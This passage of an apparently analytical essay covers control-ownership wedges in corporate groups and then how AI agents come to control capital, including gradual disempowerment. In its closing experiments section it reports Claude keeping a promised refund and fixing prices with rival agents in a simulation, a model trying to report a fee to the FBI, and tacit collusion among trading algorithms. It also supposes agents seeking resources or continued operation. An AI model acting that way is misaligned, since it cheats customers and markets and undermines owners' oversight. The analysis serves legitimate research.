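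A limit on layers reduces the wedge only if owners don't shrink their stakes to compensate. A family that owns half of each company has 25 percent of the cash flow at the second layer and 6.25 percent at the fourth. But a family that owns a quarter of each company has only 6.25 percent at the second layer, and a quarter of the votes may be enough for control when the other shareholders are small. Israeli owners do not seem to have shrunk their stakes. Hamdani and colleagues found that the average controlling stake stayed the same and that wedges in the surviving groups became smaller.

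The number of groups fell from 34 in 2008 to 13 in 2019, and their share of the market fell from over 70 percent in 2010 to about 30 percent. Much of this would have happened without the law. The decline began before it, and many groups were so deep in debt after the financial crisis that creditors took their companies. The largest group, IDB, was close to failing in 2013 and went to a new controlling shareholder.

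Israel's law directly affected 37 listed companies, 28 through the limit on layers and nine through the separation of finance from other business. In 21 cases the owner removed a layer by taking a company private or merging it with another company in the group. The same family still ran the same business, which disappointed people who wanted to reduce the family's economic power. But these deals did reduce the wedge, because the controller had to buy out the minority shareholders and now bears the losses they used to share. Whether the minority did well depends on the price they received. Israel's experience shows that such a rule can remove wedges, but Hamdani and colleagues did not measure the law's effect on firm value.

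### Korea's changing rules

Korea has tried more kinds of rules than any of the other countries. In 1986 it restricted companies in the same group from holding each other's shares, then added many exemptions. It also limited the votes that a group's insurers and other financial companies could cast, relaxed the limit over time, and abolished it in 2009.

In 1999, after the Asian crisis, the government lifted its ban on holding companies so that groups would replace tangled ownership with a simple chain. The new rules set a minimum stake at each layer, rising to 100 percent at the fourth, which directly caps the wedge. From 2001, half the directors of large companies had to be independent, and new laws made it easier for shareholders to sue.

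The groups kept growing. Between 2001 and 2017, Korea's nominal GDP rose by about 170 percent, while Samsung's assets rose by 570 percent and Hyundai Motor's by more than 600 percent. Seven of the ten largest groups in 2001 were still in the top ten in 2018. Hamdani and colleagues conclude that rules about boards and disclosure did little to curb the groups, partly because support for reform faded whenever the government changed.

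A group's size is a poor measure of how well its minority shareholders are protected, because a group can grow and also treat them more fairly. Samsung's growth came mostly from the success of Samsung Electronics, in which outside investors shared. Black, Jang and colleagues linked the reform of Korean boards to less tunneling, which is what such a reform should achieve.

In 2014 Korea prohibited large business groups from creating new ownership loops but let them keep existing ones. In 2025 it extended directors' duty of loyalty, previously owed only to the company, to shareholders as well. The change matters when a company issues underpriced shares to its controller, which hurts the other shareholders but not the company itself.

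### Exchanges and index providers

Stock exchanges have mostly set the rules on dual-class shares. The New York Stock Exchange began to object to non-voting common stock in the late 1920s, soon after the Dodge Brothers offering, and banned it in 1940, with exceptions such as Ford in 1956. In the 1980s many companies wanted unequal votes as a defense against takeovers, and the rival exchange NASDAQ allowed them. According to *Dual-Class Share Structure* (Xu, 2020), the New York exchange had to give up its ban to stay competitive.

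In 1988 the SEC adopted Rule 19c-4, which barred listed companies from reducing the votes of existing shareholders but still let companies go public with two classes of shares. The SEC argued that small shareholders seldom study such proposals, that managers can pressure large ones, and that the higher dividends offered for giving up votes amounted to a bribe. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge replied that inattentive shareholders are a problem in every corporate vote, and that courts could deal with pressure by enforcing directors' duties.

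A federal court struck the rule down in 1990 because the SEC had exceeded its powers. At the SEC's urging, several exchanges then adopted much the same distinction. The distinction makes economic sense because investors can pay less for their shares only if they know about the unequal votes when they buy. But it doesn't limit a wedge that grows without a charter change, as Google's did when early investors sold their ten-vote shares.

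Some index providers have also tried to limit the wedge by excluding companies. Funds that track an index buy whatever is in it, so an excluded company loses some buyers. In 2017, after the social media company Snap sold non-voting shares to the public, S&P closed its main American indexes to new companies with multiple share classes. Existing members such as Google and Facebook stayed in. S&P reversed the decision in 2023. FTSE Russell required that public shareholders hold more than 5 percent of a company's votes. MSCI kept companies with multiple share classes in its main indexes and offered separate indexes that take voting rights into account.

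The 5 percent test doesn't measure the wedge very well. Suppose a founder owns all the ten-vote shares and the public owns all the one-vote shares.

| Founder's equity | Founder's votes | Wedge | Passes the 5 percent test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95.9% | 25.9 points | No |
| 40% | 87.0% | 47.0 points | Yes |
| 10% | 52.6% | 42.6 points | Yes |

The founder who fails is the one who bears most of any loss. What the test does catch is a company like Snap.

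Founders have chosen unequal votes more often over the long run. Xu counts 6 dual-class offerings in 2006 and 27 in 2015, and Adams and Ferreira's figures show a large rise between 2000 and 2025. This suggests that exclusion from an index may not have deterred many founders after 2017, but the share might have risen even faster without it, so these figures can't settle how much it mattered.

Elsewhere the rules have loosened, mostly because exchanges compete for listings, which also led New York to loosen its rules in the 1980s. An exchange earns fees from the companies it attracts, while investors bear the losses caused by a bad controller. Hong Kong had turned away the Chinese internet company Alibaba, which listed in New York in 2014. In 2018 both Hong Kong and Singapore began to accept companies with unequal votes, capped at ten votes per share. Britain relaxed its listing rules in 2024.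 In the same year the European Union adopted a directive requiring member states to let companies use multiple-vote shares when they join certain smaller markets, and gave them until December 2026 to put it into national law.

A founder can still keep a majority of the votes with just over 9 percent of the equity under a limit of ten votes per share, but would need more than a third under a limit of two.

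### Limiting the stake or policing the deals

Rules that force a controller to hold more equity have different effects from rules that make diversion harder, as the two earlier models show. A family might hold 12.5 percent of the cash-flow rights in the firm at the bottom of a three-level pyramid, in a country with weak law (*k* = 2). One reform removes a layer, which raises the family's share to 25 percent. Another keeps the pyramid but doubles the cost of diverting money.

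| | Share of profits diverted | Multiplier in the project formula |
|---|---|---|
| No reform | 43.8% | 7 |
| One layer fewer | 37.5% | 3 |
| Diversion twice as costly | 21.9% | 7 |

Policing deals between the family's companies does more to control loans and fees than limiting the wedge does. But it doesn't stop the family from keeping a subsidiary it enjoys owning or backing a poor project that brings it prestige, because neither involves a suspicious transaction. Improving those decisions requires the family to own more of the company. Doubling the cost of diversion is easy to assume in a model but hard to achieve in a country with slow courts, whereas a regulator can count layers of ownership from a shareholder register.

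Owners can get around a rule that counts layers by switching to another device. American law made pyramids expensive but still allowed dual-class shares, which are now the usual way for an American founder to keep control with a small stake.

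## What control means for an AI agent that owns nothing

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as trades or payments with limited human approval of each step. It can direct money without owning any of it, whereas even the Van Sweringen brothers held a quarter of 1 percent of the capital in the railroad at the bottom of their pyramid. People have begun to connect AI agents to brokerage accounts and payment services. Whether the wedge can measure the power this gives the agents depends on what researchers count as control.

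### Trading accounts, payments and votes

In September 2026, the American broker Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts 2026) describes how they work. A customer picks a model made by OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English, such as to buy $200 of Ford stock or to look for opportunities overnight. The agent trades from a dedicated account, and the customer can limit how much it trades at a time. By default, the agent must ask the customer before each trade, but the customer can turn this setting off, according to *Sztuczna inteligencja będzie zarządzać kontami tradingowymi u klientów Robinhooda*, a report in the Polish financial daily Parkiet.

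More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version. By late September, agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. If all those transactions came from these customers' accounts, that would be about 200 a day per customer, more than most would read.

Roberts doesn't say how much money the accounts hold, and the number of accounts is a poor substitute. 150,000 accounts would hold $150 million at an average of $1,000 each, or $3 billion at an average of $20,000. A Robinhood vice president told Parkiet that he expects very few customers to commit much of their wealth at first, with larger sums following over several years.

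Interactive Brokers, another American broker, lets clients move money into an "AI Partition", where a connected AI system can submit orders without approval for each one. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase began letting assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and make payments from users' accounts, within limits users set. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) also reports a warning from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, that agents can act beyond their authority. An agent may therefore be able to do more than the limit in an account's settings allows.

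Trading volume is a misleading measure of how much money agents control. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* quotes the American head of the broker Moomoo, who estimates that agents could execute about 20 percent of its trading volume by the end of 2026. An agent that trades the same $1,000 ten times a day adds $10,000 to the daily volume. If agents traded the money they control 25 times as often as other customers traded theirs, they could account for 20 percent of the volume with 1 percent of the money.

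The largest sums are in shareholder voting, where it is harder to tell how much the AI decides. At the start of 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management business stopped using proxy advisers (firms that recommend how investors should vote) when voting at American companies, and replaced them with an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) says the platform will analyze data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers.

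ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* puts the business's assets at over $4.5 trillion, while a press report quoted in Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* puts them at more than $7 trillion. Both figures are larger than the amount Proxy IQ controls, because the change covers only votes at American companies and the platform makes recommendations that people can reject. Its influence depends on how often those people follow a recommendation without looking further.

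### What an AI system can hold in law

The law generally doesn't let an AI system own shares or sit on a board. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* explains that American agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, requires both the principal and the agent to be persons. An AI agent is therefore not a legal agent, and the law treats it as a tool of whoever uses it.

Companies, however, count as legal persons, and Bayern (2016) argued that an AI system might be able to run one with no human in charge of it. American states let the founders of a limited liability company write most of its internal rules. A founder could write an operating agreement that commits the company to follow an AI system's decisions, then withdraw as its only member, or owner. The company could still own property and sign contracts, but no member could overrule the software.

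In another version, the founder sets up two companies with the same agreement, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both, so that neither is left without members. This is the extreme case of the cross-holdings found in Asian business groups. The formula for adding up payments around an ownership loop works only if some money leaves the loop each time, and here none does, because the two companies can only pay the same dollar back and forth. The AI system has all the control, and no person or company outside the loop has cash-flow rights.

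In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) considers legal entities with no human controllers dangerous. A legislature could respond by requiring every company to have a human member, but Bayern (2019) doubts that this would achieve much. A company could have thousands of members who are powerless because its agreement lets them act only unanimously. He also notes that a company formed in one place can usually operate in others, so a single permissive jurisdiction might be enough to get around the requirement. A stricter law could require a named person with the power to overrule the software, though regulators would have to check whether that person ever used it.

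Arbel (2026) proposes the A-corp, a company that humans own but AI systems run. The company would own the computing power and other resources the systems need, and courts could trace the systems' actions to a human owner. Arbel expects the AI systems running an A-corp to share control only with systems that have the same goals, so the company would respond predictably to legal incentives such as liability. The human owners would hold all the votes and all the equity, so at an A-corp with one vote per share, a shareholder register would show no wedge even if the owners decided almost nothing.

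### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But a boss who knows little about a proposal will usually approve it for fear of choosing something worse, which gives the subordinate real authority.

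In their model, the boss learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed boss chooses her favorite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his favorite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. Here *α* measures how closely their interests match. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before the cost of informing herself, the boss can expect

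*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Suppose an investor's best option in each decision is worth $100,000. The investor studies one decision in 20, and an AI agent is informed 90 percent of the time. The agent then has real authority over 85.5 percent of decisions (0.95 × 0.9). The investor can expect $73,400 per decision if *α* is 0.8, but only $22,100 if it is 0.2. A measure of real authority therefore shows how much depends on the agent's choices, but not whether those choices are good for the investor.

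The value of checking also depends on *α*. Checking every decision instead of none would gain the investor $28,000 per decision if *α* is 0.8 and $82,000 if it is 0.2. An investor with good reason to trust the agent will sensibly check less, and the records will look the same as a careless investor's.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including an overloaded boss, urgent decisions and a group of owners who each gain little from stepping in. All of these could apply to AI agents. A customer can't study 200 transactions a day, and some opportunities will disappear before anyone reads the agent's proposal.

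### Measuring an agent's control

An AI agent's control over a pool of capital can be defined as the share of that capital whose use the agent decides in practice. Researchers could estimate it from three things that account settings and logs may show:

- how much the agent may commit at its own discretion without approval
- how often people change or reject its other proposals
- how quickly they can withdraw its authority

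Discretion matters because some orders carry out a decision the owner has already made. Interactive Brokers gives the example of a client who tells the system to trim, each morning, any position above 10 percent of the portfolio back to 8 percent. The system places these orders without asking, but it is following a rule the client chose.

In a hypothetical case, a company lets an AI agent manage its $100 million of spare cash. The agent can trade $40 million on its own but needs the finance staff's approval to trade the other $60 million. The staff approve 95 percent of its proposals without reading them and study the rest closely.

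| What counts as the agent's control | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Only the money it can trade freely | $40 million | 40% |
| That money and the unread proposals, if the staff study the largest ones, worth half of the $60 million | $70 million | 70% |
| That money and the unread proposals, if all proposals are the same size | $97 million | 97% |

If the proposals are equal, the agent controls between 40 and 97 percent of the money. The share is 40 percent if the staff's right to refuse gives them full control of the $60 million, and 97 percent if that right gives them no control when they don't read the proposal.

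Staff may also approve a proposal unchanged because they agree with it. An approval log doesn't show whether they agreed or weren't paying attention, but an experiment might. The company could plant proposals that break its investment policy and count how many the staff approve. Staff who read few proposals in full might still stop a third of the planted ones because something in the title looked wrong. That would suggest the agent could get its way on about $40 million of the $60 million, for a total of 80 percent.

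The approval rate also depends on what people are approving. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, approve 97 percent of its permission requests but reject 39 percent of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Investors might likewise approve nearly every trade but reject many strategies. Another Anthropic study, summarized in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that experienced Claude Code users let more steps through automatically but also interrupted the system more often. So people who stop approving each step may still be supervising the system.

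The faster the staff can withdraw an agent's control, the less damage it can do. If the agent in the invented case can trade at most $2 million an hour, and the staff need three hours to notice a problem and shut it off, it can commit $6 million in that time. Without an hourly limit, it could commit the full $40 million. The damage also depends on how easily the staff can undo a commitment. They can usually sell a government bond the next day, but they may never recover a payment to a fraudulent supplier.

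An agent's control differs from a shareholder's. A family with 51 percent of the votes can decide what a company does with all its money, while an agent that manages 40 percent of the cash decides only about that 40 percent. A control threshold such as 20 percent therefore makes no sense for an agent.

### Why the wedge adds nothing for the agent

The agent in the invented case has no cash-flow rights, so the ratio of its control rights to its cash-flow rights is undefined, and the difference between them is just its control, 40 or 97 points. Entering the two rights separately in a regression doesn't help, because cash-flow rights are zero for every agent and so can't explain why their results differ. The same problem arises with the trustees of an old-fashioned voting trust if they own none of the shares.

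The gap is more useful when measured from the owners' side, as the share of capital that people own minus the share they still control. In the invented case, the company owns $100 million and its staff control between $3 million and $60 million of it, so the gap is again 40 to 97 percentage points. When people own all the capital and agents make every decision that people don't, the gap equals the agents' share of control.

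When AI systems control capital that no person owns, their share of control is larger than the gap between what people own and what people control. Suppose people own $90 billion of a country's $100 billion of capital, and companies without human members own the rest. AI systems decide how to use $30 billion of the people's capital and all $10 billion of the companies'. They control 40 percent of the total, but the gap is 30 points, because people own 90 percent and control 60 percent. The gap counts only capital whose human owners bear the results of AI systems' decisions. The wedge measures something similar for minority shareholders, who also own more than they control.

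But many owners had handed over their decisions long before AI. A saver in a pension fund may own $50,000 of investments without choosing any of them. If the fund's managers delegate half of their decisions to an AI system, the saver still decides on none of the money, so the gap stays at 100 percent. The clients whose shares JPMorgan votes had also given up the voting decision already, when outside advisers made the recommendations. A measure of AI control has to separate what owners decide, what other people decide for them and what AI systems decide.

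### The company behind the agent

Some people would say that the real controller is the company that builds or operates the AI system. Fortune (2026) argues this about JPMorgan, which it says now controls the machinery of shareholder voting that it once condemned. On this view, Proxy IQ is just a tool JPMorgan uses to exercise its power. The ordinary wedge then works well, because JPMorgan votes shares whose gains and losses belong mainly to its clients.

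It is harder to say who controls a Robinhood agent. The customer writes the instructions, Robinhood runs the service, and OpenAI or Anthropic supplies the model. Robinhood argues that hosting an agent is not financial advice and compares the agent's suggestions and actions to a customer asking the internet or a friend. Roberts writes that it is unclear who would be liable if something went wrong.

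These companies can have a financial interest in the agent without a share of the customer's profits. Robinhood will charge for most models based on usage, and has not said whether it shares that revenue with the developers. If it does, both Robinhood and the developers may earn more when agents do more work, even if the customers lose money.

A developer could also have influence that doesn't show up in any one account. Suppose the same model manages $40 million at each of 1,000 companies. Each company would record the agent's control as 40 percent of its cash, but the model would direct $40 billion in all. If an update made the model slightly more willing to buy bank shares, a large amount of money could move without any owner changing an instruction. Roberts raises the possibility that agents might confer and move together into or out of an asset, but agents that share a model might move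 together without conferring.

However, the developer does not necessarily choose the trades. It may have the right to replace the model without knowing what the model will buy tomorrow. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the developer would have formal authority over the model, and the agent would have real authority over the trades. Researchers should therefore record who can stop or change the agent separately from who makes its everyday decisions.

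### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy without any AI system seizing it. It holds that the economy serves people fairly well largely because it depends on their labor and spending. About 60 percent of US GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI systems replace human workers, wages become a smaller share of income, people have less to spend relative to the rest of the economy, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

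Companies would also delegate more decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers to AI agents. A company that checked every decision would be slower than competitors that didn't, and might eventually go out of business. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials.

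Kulveit and colleagues accept that owning capital could let people share in the growth, but they expect people's role in economic decisions to diminish anyway. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership does not preserve power when technology changes fast, as England's landed aristocracy found during the industrial revolution. If they are right, the gap between what people own and what they decide would widen while ownership statistics barely changed.

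They propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. In the invented case, the $40 million is close to the second measure, and the unread proposals fall under the first if they count as major decisions. But spending is a better measure of control for some agents than for others. An agent that buys $1 million of parts a month spends $12 million in a year, while one that trades the same $1 million every day adds up a much larger total with only $1 million to use.

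The current cases are weak evidence for the larger argument. Robinhood's customers can cap what an agent trades, and probably start with small amounts. *Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly an argument about what could happen, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios by examining their mechanisms. An important step in the argument is the claim that competition will stop owners from taking back their authority. Researchers could test this by checking whether companies that keep human approval lose business compared with similar companies that drop it.

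Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on AI ownership and mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, though they expect companies to look for ways around such rules. Limits on ownership would not affect the agent in the hypothetical case, because it owns nothing. A rule requiring human approval would apply to the agent, but the finance staff could comply by approving every proposal without reading it.

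## Whether the predictions hold for controllers that do not consume

Approving an AI agent's proposals without reading them does no harm if the agent proposes what its owners would have chosen anyway. The theory of the wedge gives a reason to expect worse proposals, because a controller with little equity prefers projects that bring private benefits. But these benefits are usually things that people enjoy, such as money, prestige or jobs for relatives, and an AI agent has no obvious use for them.

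### The project formula with no equity

In Bebchuk and colleagues' project formula, the controller weighs a private benefit, *b*, against a share, *a*, of the lost cash flow, *L* + *b*. A controller with no equity bears none of that loss, so they choose the project with the private benefit, however small it is. If the private benefit is also zero, the controller has no reason to prefer either project, and the model doesn't predict which one they will choose.

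Even a tiny equity stake can be enough to make a controller choose the better project if the private benefit from the worse one is also tiny. Suppose the worse project costs shareholders $20 million. A controller with 0.01 percent of the equity bears $2,000 of that loss, and will choose the better project unless the worse one brings a private benefit of more than $2,000.

La Porta and colleagues' model of diversion assumes that a diverted dollar is worth a dollar to the controller. If it is worth only *v* dollars, the share of profits diverted becomes (*v* − *a*)/*k* instead of (1 − *a*)/*k*. Controllers who have no use for the money (*v* = 0) divert nothing, even if they hold no equity and the law is weak.

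Whether the predictions hold therefore depends on what takes the place of private benefit. Some people already control companies whose profits they can't keep, and their record offers a first test.

### Foundations, states and index funds

An industrial foundation is a foundation that owns a business. It has no owners or members, and it can give its profits away only as charity, according to *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023). Such foundations are most common in Denmark, where one controls the shipping company A. P. Møller-Mærsk. Schroeder and Thomsen, in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, list the survival of the owned company, philanthropy and support for the founding family as typical goals of these foundations.

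The foundation may own much of the company's equity, so a shareholder register might show little or no wedge. But the foundation's board members have secure control and no claim to the profits. If controllers needed a personal stake to run a company well, these companies should do badly.

The predictions don't seem to hold for controllers that do not consume, such as foundations. In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, Thomsen (1996) compared the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that foundation-owned companies performed slightly better than the rest. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from several countries, concluded that foundation-owned companies are financially sustainable, pay their staff well and dismiss fewer people, but need good governance.

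Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, found that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less, and scored higher on an index of long-term behavior. Both patient owners and owners who avoid difficult decisions would behave this way. The profit figures fit patience better, though founders probably donate companies that are already doing well, which would bias the comparison in favor of foundation ownership. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Corrigendum*, later disclosed that nine industrial foundations had helped pay for the research.

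Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, compared the foundations and found that companies performed better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. A separate board sees the company mainly through its results and may come to judge them as an owner would. Something other than equity can apparently make people care about profits, though less so when they supervise themselves.

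State-owned companies are a less encouraging case. Officials control them, while taxpayers bear the losses. Officials can't keep the profits but may gain votes by protecting jobs or keeping prices low. In *State-Owned and Privately Owned Firms* (2001), Dewenter and Malatesta compared the world's largest companies and found that government-owned ones were less profitable and employed more labor relative to their size. Some of this difference may reflect deliberate policy, which voters might support even if it lowers profits.

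Index fund managers vote the shares that their funds hold for millions of savers. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, argue that fund managers have strong incentives to spend too little on overseeing companies and to defer too much to corporate managers. Suppose a fund owns 5 percent of a company worth $10 billion and charges savers 0.1 percent a year. If better oversight raised the company's value by 1 percent, the savers would gain $5 million, but the fund manager would collect only $5,000 more a year in fees. That wouldn't cover an analyst's salary, so a fund manager who considered only fees would not hire one.

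Kahan and Rock replied in *Index Funds and Corporate Governance* (2020) that the largest fund managers hold so many companies that the extra fees add up. The same gain at 500 such companies would bring in $2.5 million a year, enough to pay for research on questions that come up at every company, such as how directors are elected. Fisch, Hamdani and Davidoff Solomon argued in *The New Titans of Wall Street* (2019) that index funds also compete with other funds for savers' money. Both replies are stronger for general voting policies than for the problems of a single company. The harm that Bebchuk and Hirst describe comes from neglect and can occur without theft.

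### A quiet life, or growth for its own sake

Managers who are safe from removal can also harm shareholders without taking anything. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, studied American state laws that made hostile takeovers harder. These laws apply to companies incorporated in the state, even if their factories are elsewhere. They could therefore compare factories in the same state, some owned by companies that a new law protected and some not, which removes the effect of local business conditions.

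At protected companies, wages rose, especially for white-collar workers. Managers closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and both productivity and profitability fell. The managers apparently preferred avoiding conflict to building empires. Foundation-owned companies also pay well and dismiss fewer people, but without an obvious loss of profit, so good pay and few dismissals don't by themselves indicate a problem.

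Competition seems to limit the damage. In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, Giroud and Mueller found that operating performance dropped significantly after such laws only in industries with little competition. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies also rose in those industries, but not in competitive ones.

Jensen had described the opposite failing in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (1986). Free cash flow is the money left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Managers often spend it on growth anyway, because a bigger company brings them more power and usually higher pay. His main example was the American oil industry, where cash-rich companies kept drilling after exploration had stopped being profitable, and bought retailing and office-equipment businesses. He recommended debt, which forces managers to pay the money out.

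An economist could not have predicted which of the two these managers would do from their low equity alone. An AI agent's equity would not be enough to predict its behavior either, because that depends on what its training has taught it to pursue.

### Who controls two AI developers

Two companies that train such models have given control to bodies meant to put a public mission ahead of profit. Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

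Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees and is designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company, according to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust holds one special share that elects four of the seven directors, and the seven founders jointly hold another that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Neither share carries economic rights, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly.

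The trust's majority may be weaker than it looks. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the fourth director, and the founders are likely to control that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, will sit on the committee. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

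The founders have an economic stake through ordinary shares. The holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* total about 1.7 billion shares, including some options. That is roughly 13 percent of the shares outstanding at the offering, or 9 percent if all options and similar claims become shares.

The founders have also pledged 80 percent of their wealth to charity. If they care about a donated dollar as much as one they spend, the pledge changes nothing in the project formula. If they care only about what they keep, their effective stake falls from 13 percent to 2.6 percent, and the multiplier rises from about 7 to 37.

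The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has the sole power to appoint OpenAI's directors and can also remove them, under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025). The foundation held 26 percent of the company's equity and a warrant for more shares when the restructuring closed in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

| Controller | Power | Economic stake |
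|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of Anthropic's seven directors, one with the committee's consent | None |
| Anthropic's founders | 50.1% of votes on most other matters, plus the votes of their own shares | About 13% |
| OpenAI Foundation | All of OpenAI's directors | 26% in October 2025 |

A dollar lost at OpenAI therefore cost the foundation 26 cents that it could have given away, while the same loss at Anthropic costs the trust nothing. But when OpenAI restructured, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI promised to separate only one more within a year. Hansmann and Thomsen's results suggest that this overlap is the weaker arrangement, although they studied established Danish businesses rather than fast-growing AI companies.

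The wedge is a poor predictor of how Anthropic's trust will act because the trustees have no equity and, by design, no private benefits. Their decisions depend on how they understand the mission and who picks them. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) reports that the trustees elect their own successors and that the trust agreement is not public. Outsiders therefore can't check how shareholders might dissolve the trust.

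A low share price wouldn't show whether the trust was failing either, because delaying a profitable but dangerous product would lower the price while serving the trust's purpose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic has warned investors it may make decisions that hurt its financial performance.

### What an AI agent might have instead

An AI agent's training gives it something like preferences, whether or not it experiences anything. Suppose an agent runs a shop, and its training has left it weighing the owner's money against pleasing customers. A customer asks for a discount that would cost the owner $10 and score 3 points for customer satisfaction. If each of the owner's dollars counts for 0.5 points, the agent refuses, because the discount would lose 5 points to gain 3. If each dollar counts for only 0.2 points, the loss is 2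 points and the agent agrees.

The weight on the owner's dollars acts like an equity stake, and the points for pleasing customers like a private benefit, so the agent can behave like a controller with a wide wedge even though it owns and consumes nothing.

A badly specified objective is the most obvious source of such a conflict. An agent rewarded for sales will choose $150,000 of sales at a $5,000 loss over $100,000 of sales at a $20,000 profit. Some customers may benefit from the mistake, but no one else does.

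The agent could also favor the company that developed or operates it, for instance if a developer trained a model to recommend its own products. The private benefit in that case is money that people consume.

A third possibility is that an agent seeks money, computing power or continued operation because these help with almost any goal. This is close to Jensen's account of growth, except that the agent would want resources as a means rather than for status. This motive is the hardest of the three to detect, because a sensible manager accumulates resources too.

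### Experiments with shops and markets

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose what to sell, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

Claude passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into discounts. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests.

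In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools largely stopped losing money. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to enforce discipline, but this agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. An agent with the same training is a poor supervisor for much the same reason that a foundation's board does worse when it overlaps with management.

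*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, simulated a similar business. Each model started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, but it lost money in its worst run. A person who tried the task once finished with $844. Models sometimes misread a delivery date and never recovered, and one tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

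Andon Labs later ran a harder version that covered a simulated year, and told the models to do whatever it took to maximize their bank balance. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, more than any earlier model. Claude also promised a customer a refund but kept the money, and agreed on prices with competing agents. A model that recognizes a simulation may behave differently with real customers, so this is only weak evidence of what it would do in an actual shop.

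In the simulation, Claude harmed customers rather than the owner because it pursued the owner's profit too single-mindedly, which is the opposite of a wedge problem. In the San Francisco shop, however, the owner paid for the agent's generosity to customers.

Trading algorithms can also serve their owners at other people's expense. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several informed traders use algorithms that learn by trial and error. The algorithms didn't communicate and weren't programmed to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively and earned higher profits than they would have under competition.

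The algorithms reached this result in two ways. When there was little random trading, they learned to hold back, and to trade aggressively for a while if the price suggested that another algorithm had not. When random trading made results noisier, some aggressive trades went badly by chance, and the algorithms all made the mistake of stopping aggressive trading altogether, which turned out to be profitable.

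Prices became less informative in both cases, so other investors lost. An investor with money in many funds could be on both sides of these trades and gain nothing overall. Under the second mechanism, a shared error in learning can produce a pattern that looks like a conspiracy.

### Telling incompetence from diversion

An agent that loses its owner's money may be serving another objective or may just be bad at the job. Random mistakes should favor no one consistently and become rarer as models improve, whereas diversion should favor someone in particular and might increase as agents become more capable.

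Most of the failures in *Vending-Bench* look like incompetence by this test, since nobody gained from a missed delivery and stronger models earned more. The discounts in the office shop are harder to classify. They consistently favored customers, which suggests a biased objective, but better tools reduced them, which suggests the agent also lacked information about costs.

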